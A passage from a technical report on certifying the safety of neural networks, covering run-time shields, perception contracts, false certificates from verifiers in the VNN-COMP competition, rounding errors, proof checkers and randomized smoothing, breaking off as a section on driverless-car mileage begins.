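Small changes to the specification can reverse a verdict. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation when the same controller acted continuously. In another benchmark, a system advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools fixed one rule for choosing it. For an aircraft that starts descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the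 encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and unsafe if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

### Overriding actions that lack a proof

A run-time shield removes the need to verify the controller. It relies on a set of safe states, from each of which some action keeps the system in the set. Before each action, the shield bounds the states that could follow. If they all lie in the set, the action goes ahead; otherwise the shield substitutes a provably safe one. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there, however large or unreliable the network proposing the actions is.

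The shield also blocks actions that would have done no harm. Suppose a system must keep its position x between −1 and 1. Each second, the controller adds u to the position and a gust adds something between −0.1 and 0.1. The shield then allows only actions that keep x + u between −0.9 and 0.9. If x = 0.8 and the controller outputs u = 0.15, a gust could push the position to 1.05, so the shield reduces u to 0.1. If all gust strengths are equally likely, the original action would have been harmless three times out of four.

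The loss of performance depends on how often the shield intervenes. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured this loss for a related device, which overrides the controller's information about its surroundings instead of its actions. In a driving simulator, a car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. In the bad-weather runs that the device made safe, the car took on average 2.8% longer than a car with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. In clear weather, where the car was already safe without the device, the trips with it took 1.0% to 4.6% longer. These figures leave out the runs in which the device failed to keep the car safe.

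### When the state comes from a camera

The proofs so far assume that the controller knows the system's state or can infer it from exact measurements. Even the lidar on Shi and colleagues' drone reports distances without noise. But a car with a camera depends on neural networks to estimate quantities such as its distance from the centre of the lane. Nobody can write a precise specification for such a network, because its errors depend on light and weather in complicated ways.

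Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues therefore put a bound on the errors between the network and the proof. This perception contract gives, for each true state, a set of possible readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment considered, the network's reading lies in the set.
- Correctness: whichever reading in the set the controller receives, its action keeps the system in the safe region.

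Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 miles per hour. Keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit guarantees that the driver never speeds, but only if the error never exceeds 5.

Researchers can prove correctness mathematically, since it concerns the controller and the equations of motion, but they cannot prove conformance this way because it concerns how a network responds to real or simulated images. They instead estimate the error bound from recorded data and test it on other data, so the proof of safety depends on a statistical claim.

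Miao and colleagues use such a contract while the car is driving, when its true state is unknown. They reverse the contract to find the states that could have produced the current reading. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these states, such as the one that puts it closest to the car in front. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always among the candidates and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

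To find the candidates, they recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and readings in three hours of simulated driving under 20 kinds of weather. They then trained a network to return a range of plausible states for each reading. On test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

That falls well short of the theorem's requirement that the condition hold at every step. If misses were independent, the chance of 50 readings in a row without one would be about 1%. In practice, misses probably cluster in certain conditions, and some are harmless because the range is wrong in the cautious direction.

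Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, covering three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the camera networks alone, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the logs of the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the predicted range, so the theorem did not apply. These were in effect false certificates, because the car relied on a wrong bound and could not detect the error. The harm from such errors also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, while another stayed safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios.

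*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing on a runway, with six state variables, and a drone flying through gates, with 12. The method narrows down the states and environments in which the system is safe, and finds conditions that may break safety, such as a low sun. An operator could then rule out automatic landing in those conditions.

Miao and colleagues still assume that experts list the environmental factors that matter most, such as the sun. If the experts omit a factor, like dirt on the lens, the analysis does not cover that hazard, and collecting more data on the listed factors would not reveal it.

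## Verifiers that wrongly report a property as proven

Coding and rounding errors can make a verifier issue false certificates even if its method is sound, and the user sees the same verdict, "proved", whether the certificate is true or false. VNN-COMP, the annual competition whose ACAS Xu benchmark appeared earlier in this report, provides a public record of such errors, but only of those that somebody exposes.

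### What a wrong answer costs

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 if it leaves the instance unresolved. If a tool's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. This is the threshold L/(L + B) from the first section, with L = 150 and B = 10.

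The calculation assumes that the organisers catch every wrong answer, but they usually don't know the right ones. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, they run the network on the second tool's counterexample. If the output violates the specification, the proof was wrong, and otherwise it counts as correct. A false proof therefore loses points only if some competitor finds a valid counterexample. If that happens with probability q, claiming a proof gains 10 − 160(1 − p)q points on average. With q = 1/4, this is positive whenever p exceeds 75%, and with q below 1/16, it is positive even for a blind guess.

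The penalty is also capped, because a tool's score on a benchmark doesn't fall below zero. On 12 control problems in 2025, the tool CORA gave 11 correct answers and one wrong one. These added up to −40 points, so its score on the benchmark was 0 instead of about 92 out of 100. More mistakes on the same problems would not have lowered that score.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table covers the regular track, made up of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. This track had 2,699 instances in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026. The table's "wrong" figures include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false certificates. Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong answers from 2025 in two ways, explained below.

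| Tool | Settled, 2025 | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance | Settled, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 1,677 | 0 |
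| ACT | – | – | – | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 254 | 955 |

In 2025, α,β-CROWN found 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples and left 124 instances, or 4.6%, unresolved. If all 124 unresolved properties are true, it failed to prove 7.7% of the true properties. NNV left 59% of the instances unresolved. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Two-fifths of the instances test whether a small network always classifies variants of a sentence correctly, and α,β-CROWN resolved all of those, as well as all 186 ACAS Xu instances. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it left 71 of 200 instances unresolved.

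*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and failed to settle 6.2% of the instances. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries an attack, then linear bounds, and never splits a problem. It settled 46% of the instances but found only 544 proofs, so it missed at least 1,438 of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

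The wrong answers have different causes. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which would produce unsupported refutations rather than false certificates. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and may report a proof when the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", so errors are expected. NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose from 5 to 94, although both competition reports list the same version of the program. If that listing is right, the increase comes from new benchmarks and rules.

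### Counterexamples that miss by a millionth

The two counts for 2025 differ because some counterexamples violated the specification on the tool's own hardware but fell just short of violating it on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001.

The choice between the exact and tolerant checks affected hundreds of verdicts. On the sentence benchmark, SobolBox reported 816 proofs. The exact check counted 21 of its answers there as wrong, and the tolerant check counted 403. On CIFAR-100, NNV took first place under the exact check, with credit for 190 proofs. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances, so the organisers must have accepted opposite answers on at least 19 of them. Under the tolerant check, those 19 proofs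 counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which could explain such errors, but Kaulen and colleagues do not trace their cause.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. The toy network's output y never exceeds 1, so the claim that y stays below 1.0000005 is true. But the input x = 1 comes within 0.0000005 of violating that claim, so the tolerant check accepts it as a counterexample and marks the proof as wrong. This may have happened to PyRAT, which lost points for two proofs about a camera-based classifier only when the tolerance was applied.

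Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't be used against another tool's proof. This protects correct proofs from borderline counterexamples, but a false proof goes unpenalised if every submitted counterexample is borderline. The counts for 2026 are therefore hard to compare with either count for 2025.

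### What agreement between verifiers shows

Cross-checking exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If one tool claims a proof and the others leave the instance unresolved, nothing contradicts the claim. This is most likely on hard instances, where errors are also hardest to notice. In one 2025 benchmark, tools had to determine whether a neural controller for a drone is stable, the kind of property discussed in the previous section. Only α,β-CROWN produced results, 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, so the 68 proofs could not be checked against another tool's answers.

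*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case from a 2023 competition, in which the verifier Marabou claimed to have proved every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant could refute any of these claims, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Tools that agree may share an error. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a software library from the α,β-CROWN project, so an error in that library could make both tools wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one tool must be wrong if both answered exactly the same question. But without a valid counterexample, disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong, and the rule that the proof then stands is only a convention.

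### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by training networks that violate a property at an input they have chosen in advance. A verifier that claims to have proved the property must then be wrong, whatever the other tools report. The counterexample also has to be hard to find, because most verifiers begin with a quick attack and would otherwise report the violation without ever attempting a proof. The construction works as follows:

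1. Take a set of inputs with their correct labels and a limit ε on the change to each input value. For half of the inputs, choose a random change within the limit and a random wrong label.
2. Train a network to give the wrong label at each chosen point. The wrong class needs to lead by only a small margin, because a large lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. The two aims conflict, and training on only the newest attack tends to undo the resistance to earlier ones. Each round therefore also uses the attacks from several recent rounds.
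4. Run a stronger attack on the finished network. Discard every planted case in which it finds a counterexample, and every case in which the network did not learn the wrong label.

The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The benchmark contains 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples in total. It exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which several of the benchmark's creators also work on.

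Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A verifier that leaves every case unresolved also passes. The 206 cases all come from one training method, so they are not a random sample of hard false properties. Even if they were, a verifier that passed all of them could still wrongly prove up to 1.4% of such properties, at 95% confidence.

The 2025 competition included 50 instances of this type, all with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. NeuralSAT and CORA received points for these proofs under the exact check, because the counterexamples that contradicted them held only with the tolerance. According to the benchmark's description, though, such claims probably indicate a bug. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions use known answers as the ground truth.

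Another benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles are known to have a solution and half are known to have none, so the benchmark can catch false refutations as well as false proofs. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each answered all 100 correctly in 2025.

A verifier can also check its own bounds when the correct verdict is unknown. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the units' outputs with the bounds it has computed. If it had computed an upper bound of 0.5 for a unit and a sample produced 0.8, the bound would be wrong even if the final verdict were right. This check takes little compute but is not exhaustive, and ACT still gave 10 wrong answers in 2026.

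### Real numbers and running code

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the output must not exceed 0.6, the same network with the same input violates the specification in one order and satisfies it in the other. Two processors may add the thousands of terms in a layer in different orders, so a counterexample found on one machine may fail on another.

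Rounding can produce a false certificate in two ways. The verifier may round an upper bound down and report a number below the true maximum. Or its bound may be correct for the function in exact arithmetic, while the deployed program, which rounds, computes slightly different values. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for every deployment.

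The possible rounding error in one unit is easy to estimate. Suppose the unit adds 3,072 products, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and their absolute values sum to 100. In single precision, the 32-bit format common on graphics cards, each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The total error is then at most about 3,072 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100, or 0.018, regardless of the order in which the computer adds the products. In double precision, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many cancel, but we can't rely on that in a proof.

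### Rounding outwards or computing with whole numbers

The standard remedy for the verifier's own rounding errors is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the computed range always contains the true one. This loosens the bounds slightly. It also slows the program, because the fast matrix routines for graphics cards generally round to the nearest representable number. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but as of 2026 they limit the claim to ordinary processors.

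Outward rounding alone does not account for rounding errors in the deployed program. A verifier can account for them by also widening the range at each unit by the largest error the program could make there, such as the 0.018 above. The certificate then holds for every order of addition, provided the hardware follows the assumed rounding rules. But the allowances accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier fails to prove a true property (a false negative) if its margin is smaller than the final allowance.

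Engineers can instead deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, the sum above becomes 1 + 2 + 3, which is 6 in any order. As long as no total becomes too large for the format, every machine that follows the same rounding rule gets the same result. However, rounding the weights to multiples of the step changes the network, so it may lose accuracy, and a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the rounded one. The verifier also has to account for the rounding after each multiplication, which turns linear functions into step functions. Simple bounds can cover this rounding by allowing half a step of error in each direction, but this makes them looser.

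### Letting a small program check the proof

A separate checker, like the one in Gokavarapu's design, removes the need to trust the verifier, but it needs a proof in a form it can check. Farkas' lemma provides one for linear inequalities. It states that if a set of them has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers, which serve as the certificate, and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

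Take the claim that the toy network's output never exceeds 1.5. Let a and b be the outputs of its two units. A violation would have to satisfy

a + b ≥ 1.5, a ≤ (x + 1)/2, and b ≤ (1 − x)/2,

where the last two inequalities are the upper lines used to bound the units. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 1.5 ≤ 1, so no violation exists. The certificate is the list (1, 1, 1). Finding such numbers in a large network can take hours, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities follow from the network.

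When the verifier splits the problem, the proof is a tree with one certificate for each final branch. The checker confirms that every final branch contains a contradiction and that the branches together cover every case.

A rounding error in the search can't make such a checker accept a false claim, provided the checker is correct and doesn't round. If a multiplier is slightly wrong, the sum may still yield a contradiction, in which case the proof is valid. Otherwise, the checker rejects the proof. Errors that would have led to false certificates therefore lead to unresolved cases instead.

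Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, but its original checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that the checking method is correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma. A user then has to trust Imandra and a small checker instead of a large verifier and its external solvers.

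Exact arithmetic is slower, and the proofs can be enormous. The verifier that certified the lidar-guided drone in the previous section examined 2.7 billion boxes, and a checkable proof would need evidence for every box it did not split further. Units with curved graphs need extra inequalities, which the checker must also confirm. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production works only with particular verifiers, so it can't be used to test most of the others. Both competition reports mention requiring proofs from all participants only as a longer-term goal.

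A checked proof still applies only to the real-number network, so the deployed program needs one of the rounding remedies too. The verifier must also have read the specification correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old specification format had no well-defined grammar, and that each team wrote its own program to read it. These programs differed in what they accepted. A tool that misreads a limit can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The new format, introduced in 2026, reduces this risk with a formal grammar and shared parsers, though some tools still fell back on the old format for constructs they could not handle.

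## Randomized smoothing and certificates that hold with stated confidence

The verifiers described so far examine a network's weights, which takes too long for the largest image classifiers. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, uses the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label's majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the result. Because the majority is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses.

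### From votes to a certified distance

The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The winner then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

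To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the image by a change δ, so the noisy copies scatter around a different point. We know only that the winning label had a share p of the copies around the original image, so we have to assume the arrangement of labels that would cause it to lose the most votes. That arrangement puts the winning label where copies of the original image are most likely relative to copies of the shifted one. For normal noise, this relative likelihood depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Moving the image to the boundary produces a tie, and after any shorter move the winning label keeps its majority.

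For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, the boundary is 1.145 away. After a shift of 0.5, the label still gets at least Φ(2.29 − 1), or 90%, of the votes.

No formula that uses only p can certify a longer distance, because the classifier with the flat boundary would produce the same vote. Cohen and colleagues also mention a later result that connects the method to Lipschitz bounds. It shows that Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the image moves, for any network, so smoothing limits this rate without restricting the network's layers.

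Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the likely winner.
2. Label another 100,000 copies and count the votes for that label. The new sample is necessary because choosing the leader and measuring its share with the same votes would bias the share upwards.
3. Compute a lower bound on p, namely the value at which a count this high or higher would have probability α, usually 0.001. For n unanimous votes this is α^(1/n), the zero-failure bound from the first section.
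4. If the lower bound is above ½, put it into the formula and issue a certificate. Otherwise abstain.

The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the leading label | Lower bound on p | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 65 of 100 | below 0.5 | none (abstains) |
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

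A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white or alter each of 1,000 values by about 8 steps out of 255.

### The certificate covers the vote

The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, a distinction that *Position* (2025) also draws. The network may change its answer after a tiny change to the image while the vote stays the same. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the voting classifier.

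The theorem concerns a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues approximate it with a finite vote that either returns a label or abstains, and has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label other than the winner of the infinite vote. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. With σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the extra abstentions were on images that the infinite vote mislabels, so accuracy was only four points lower with 100 votes (65%) than with 10,000 (69%).

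An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A change just inside the certified distance can bring the vote close to a tie, and the small vote will then usually abstain. The certificate rules out a wrong label but not an abstention, so it may be of little use for a system that is dangerous when it gives no answer.

Rounding errors inside the network matter less here than in the previous section, because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes that the noise is exactly normal and independent, which a computer can only approximate.

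### Why robust images fail to get a certificate

The finite number of votes is one cause of false negatives. With σ = 0.5, a label with a true share of 99% is safe up to a distance of at least 1.163, but 99 votes out of 100 certify a distance of only 0.675. The largest distance that unanimous votes can certify also grows very slowly with the number of votes. Certifying a distance of 2 takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a distance of 2.5 takes about 24 million. Even a network that gives every image the same label, and is therefore safe at any distance, would need this many votes.

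The certificate assumes the worst classifier, so it can be loose however many votes are taken. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose σ = 1 and the network outputs "no" when x is between −0.613 and 0.613, and "yes" otherwise. At x = 0, 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so "yes" wins and the formula certifies a distance of 0.1. But the interval contains the largest share of copies when x = 0, so "yes" also wins at every other x and the true safe distance is infinite. The formula is exact, however, for a network that separates two classes with a flat boundary.

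The procedure abstains when the vote is close. To avoid abstention, the leading label needs about 50.5% of the votes when there are 100,000, or 66% when there are 100. Some abstentions occur only because the procedure assigns all the remaining votes to one rival. If the leader has 45% and no other label has more than 10%, the winner stays the same up to a distance of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains because 45% is less than half. Cohen and colleagues accept these abstentions because the runner-up usually had most of the remaining votes in their experiments.

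Testing a model with attacks gives a rough upper limit on how many robust cases go uncertified. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It attributes the gap to using only 200 votes per certificate. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

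### What α promises

For a single image, α = 0.001 means the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing noise that leads to a false certificate. This limit applies to only one run. Someone who runs the procedure ten times and keeps the largest distance may have nearly a 1% chance of a false certificate.

The errors add up over a whole test set. With 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one can be as high as 39%. Being 99.9% confident that all 500 are true would require an α of 0.000002 for each image.

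A claim about certified accuracy needs a much smaller correction, because a few false certificates hardly change a percentage. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. After applying their correction formula, we can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 48.0% of these images are truly robust and correctly labelled. The choice of images matters more, since a sample of 500 makes the estimate for ImageNet as a whole uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

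Hu and colleagues, who build networks with a fixed limit on their rate of change, argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. They add that lowering α would take far more votes, but the formula does not support this second claim. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million shortens the certified distance only from 1.145 to 1.135. For unanimous votes the distance falls from 1.906 to 1.818, and doubling the number of votes restores it. At such a low α, a coding error may well be a more likely source of false certificates than an unlucky draw of noise. Their stronger objection is that smoothing already requires tens of thousands of votes.

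### Results on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean photographs usually handles noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead denoised the images with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, before passing them to an ordinary classifier. They ran the diffusion model for a single step, because repeated steps tended to add false details that caused misclassifications. Neither network needed further training.

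The table shows certified accuracy in percent at five Euclidean distances, with the ordinary accuracy of the same voting classifier in brackets. The middle row shows the best earlier result at each distance, taken from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
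| Best earlier results, as of 2022 | 57.0 (68.0) | 44.6 (57.0) | 39.8 (49.8) | 30.4 (49.8) | 23.4 (49.8) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |

The best deterministic result given earlier for a distance of 1 was 22.4%, less than half of what the diffusion denoiser achieved. But Carlini and colleagues had the advantage of large networks that others had trained on additional data.

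Longer distances need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of clean images correctly, but the vote is right on only 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1. At a distance of 3, their method is ten points worse than the best earlier one. They suspect this is because the denoiser adds objects that were not in the image when the noise is very strong. The number of votes may also contribute, since they took only 10,000 per image. With that many votes, a certificate for a distance of 3 at σ = 1 allows at most three dissenting votes.

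As with the Lipschitz networks, ordinary accuracy puts an upper bound on the false negatives. At a distance of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues failed to certify at most 14% of the robust, correctly labelled images. At a distance of 3, the upper bound is 78%, which is too loose to give a good estimate of how many they missed.

Two papers from 2025 report further gains:

- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to recognise an image at every noise level, so that no separate denoiser is necessary. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at long distances, at about 1/85 of the computing cost.
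- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. They report advantages over earlier methods of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

Choosing σ separately for each image can break the proof, because an attacker's small change to the image might lead to a different σ. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, and certify a distance within which its choice stays the same. The final certificate covers the shorter of this distance and the one certified for the prediction. Each step may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α even if the failures are related. The second classifier increases computation by about 60%.

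### The cost of voting

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that the usual 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. Denoisers add to the time. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds, with images processed in batches of 32. At that speed, 10,000 votes take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, or over four hours if it covers only one copy. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per image, also with 10,000 votes, for another diffusion method that denoises in many steps.

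The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer votes. In the example with a 99% majority, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 cuts computation by a factor of 100 and shortens the certified distance by 14%. The reduction is less attractive for images with nearly unanimous votes, where the maximum certified distance falls from 1.906 to 1.232.

Some newer methods avoid most of the voting but change what the guarantee means. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates its predictions once on other data. Such calibration normally supports a claim about the share of correct certificates among similar images, not about each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network near the image by a linear function and samples from a simple distribution based on it. It reports speedups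 of up to 494 times on small devices. The paper offers a theoretical justification, but its confidence bound covers the error from sampling this distribution, not the error of the approximation. A bad approximation could therefore produce false certificates more often than α allows, so the paper's accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Sampling is a more serious problem for models that take much longer to run than an image classifier. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual number of samples as impractical for large models that answer questions about pictures, and studies how the certified distance depends on that number. These models produce text instead of a label, so a separate classifier first sorts the answers into groups such as harmful and harmless. The certificate is then a claim that the group stays the same,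 and it is only as meaningful as the sorting.

### Per-pixel changes in high dimension

Smoothing certifies a prediction against input changes up to a Euclidean distance R. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that, for a picture with d values, such a certificate covers per-pixel changes only up to R/√d.

For CIFAR-10 images, a distance of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that distance after some extra training. The best deterministic method in the earlier table certified about the same share at 2/255, 65.1%, but the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 12 points higher. Extra data helped again, since the certified share was 63.8% without it. Smoothing does worse at 8/255, which requires a distance of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% even at a distance of 1, while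 the best deterministic method certified 40.4% at 8/255.

A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √d is 388. To cover changes of up to 8/255 in each value, the certified distance would have to be 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that would require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Several theorems from 2020 show that a different kind of noise would not help much. In these theorems, the size of a change is its p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the individual changes. The p-norm is Euclidean length for p = 2 and approaches the largest single change as p grows.

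- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove for a broad class of noise that the largest certifiable distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For per-pixel changes this is 1/√d, which normal noise already achieves up to a constant factor.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise that protects every base classifier must have a variance that grows as d^(1 − 2/p) for almost all pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the picture.

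Whether higher resolution makes the problem harder depends on how much the pixels repeat each other. Cohen and colleagues point out that if a picture has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of four halves the noise. One can therefore double σ, and with it the certified distance, without losing accuracy. Since √d also doubles, the per-pixel limit stays the same. With σ = 3.2 on a 224-by-224 picture, averaging 7-by-7 blocks gives a 32-by-32 picture with noise of 0.46, about the level that a CIFAR-10 picture needs for a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Higher resolution alone therefore does not make the problem harder, but averaging removes fine detail that some classifiers need.

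*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites as its motivation a limit on Euclidean certificates that needs a similar qualification. The limit multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for normal noise. The product is about 5σ in any dimension, so the certified distance shrinks only if σ does.

The theorems apply only to methods that rely on the vote share alone. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), such methods cannot certify useful accuracy at per-pixel distances much beyond the order of 1/√d. An earlier algorithm that also used other statistics of the network's outputs certified larger distances but was 100 times slower. Other proposed methods sample from two noise distributions to learn more about the base classifier, or reduce the dimension of the image before adding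 noise.

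## Driverless cars and the miles needed to bound fatal crashes

Nobody can write a complete specification of safe driving for a verifier to check, so the main evidence of a driverless fleet's safety is its record on the road. Showing that a fleet is involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers requires an upper bound on its death rate that is below the human rate. Fatal crashes are so rare that establishing such a bound takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

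### The RAND calculation

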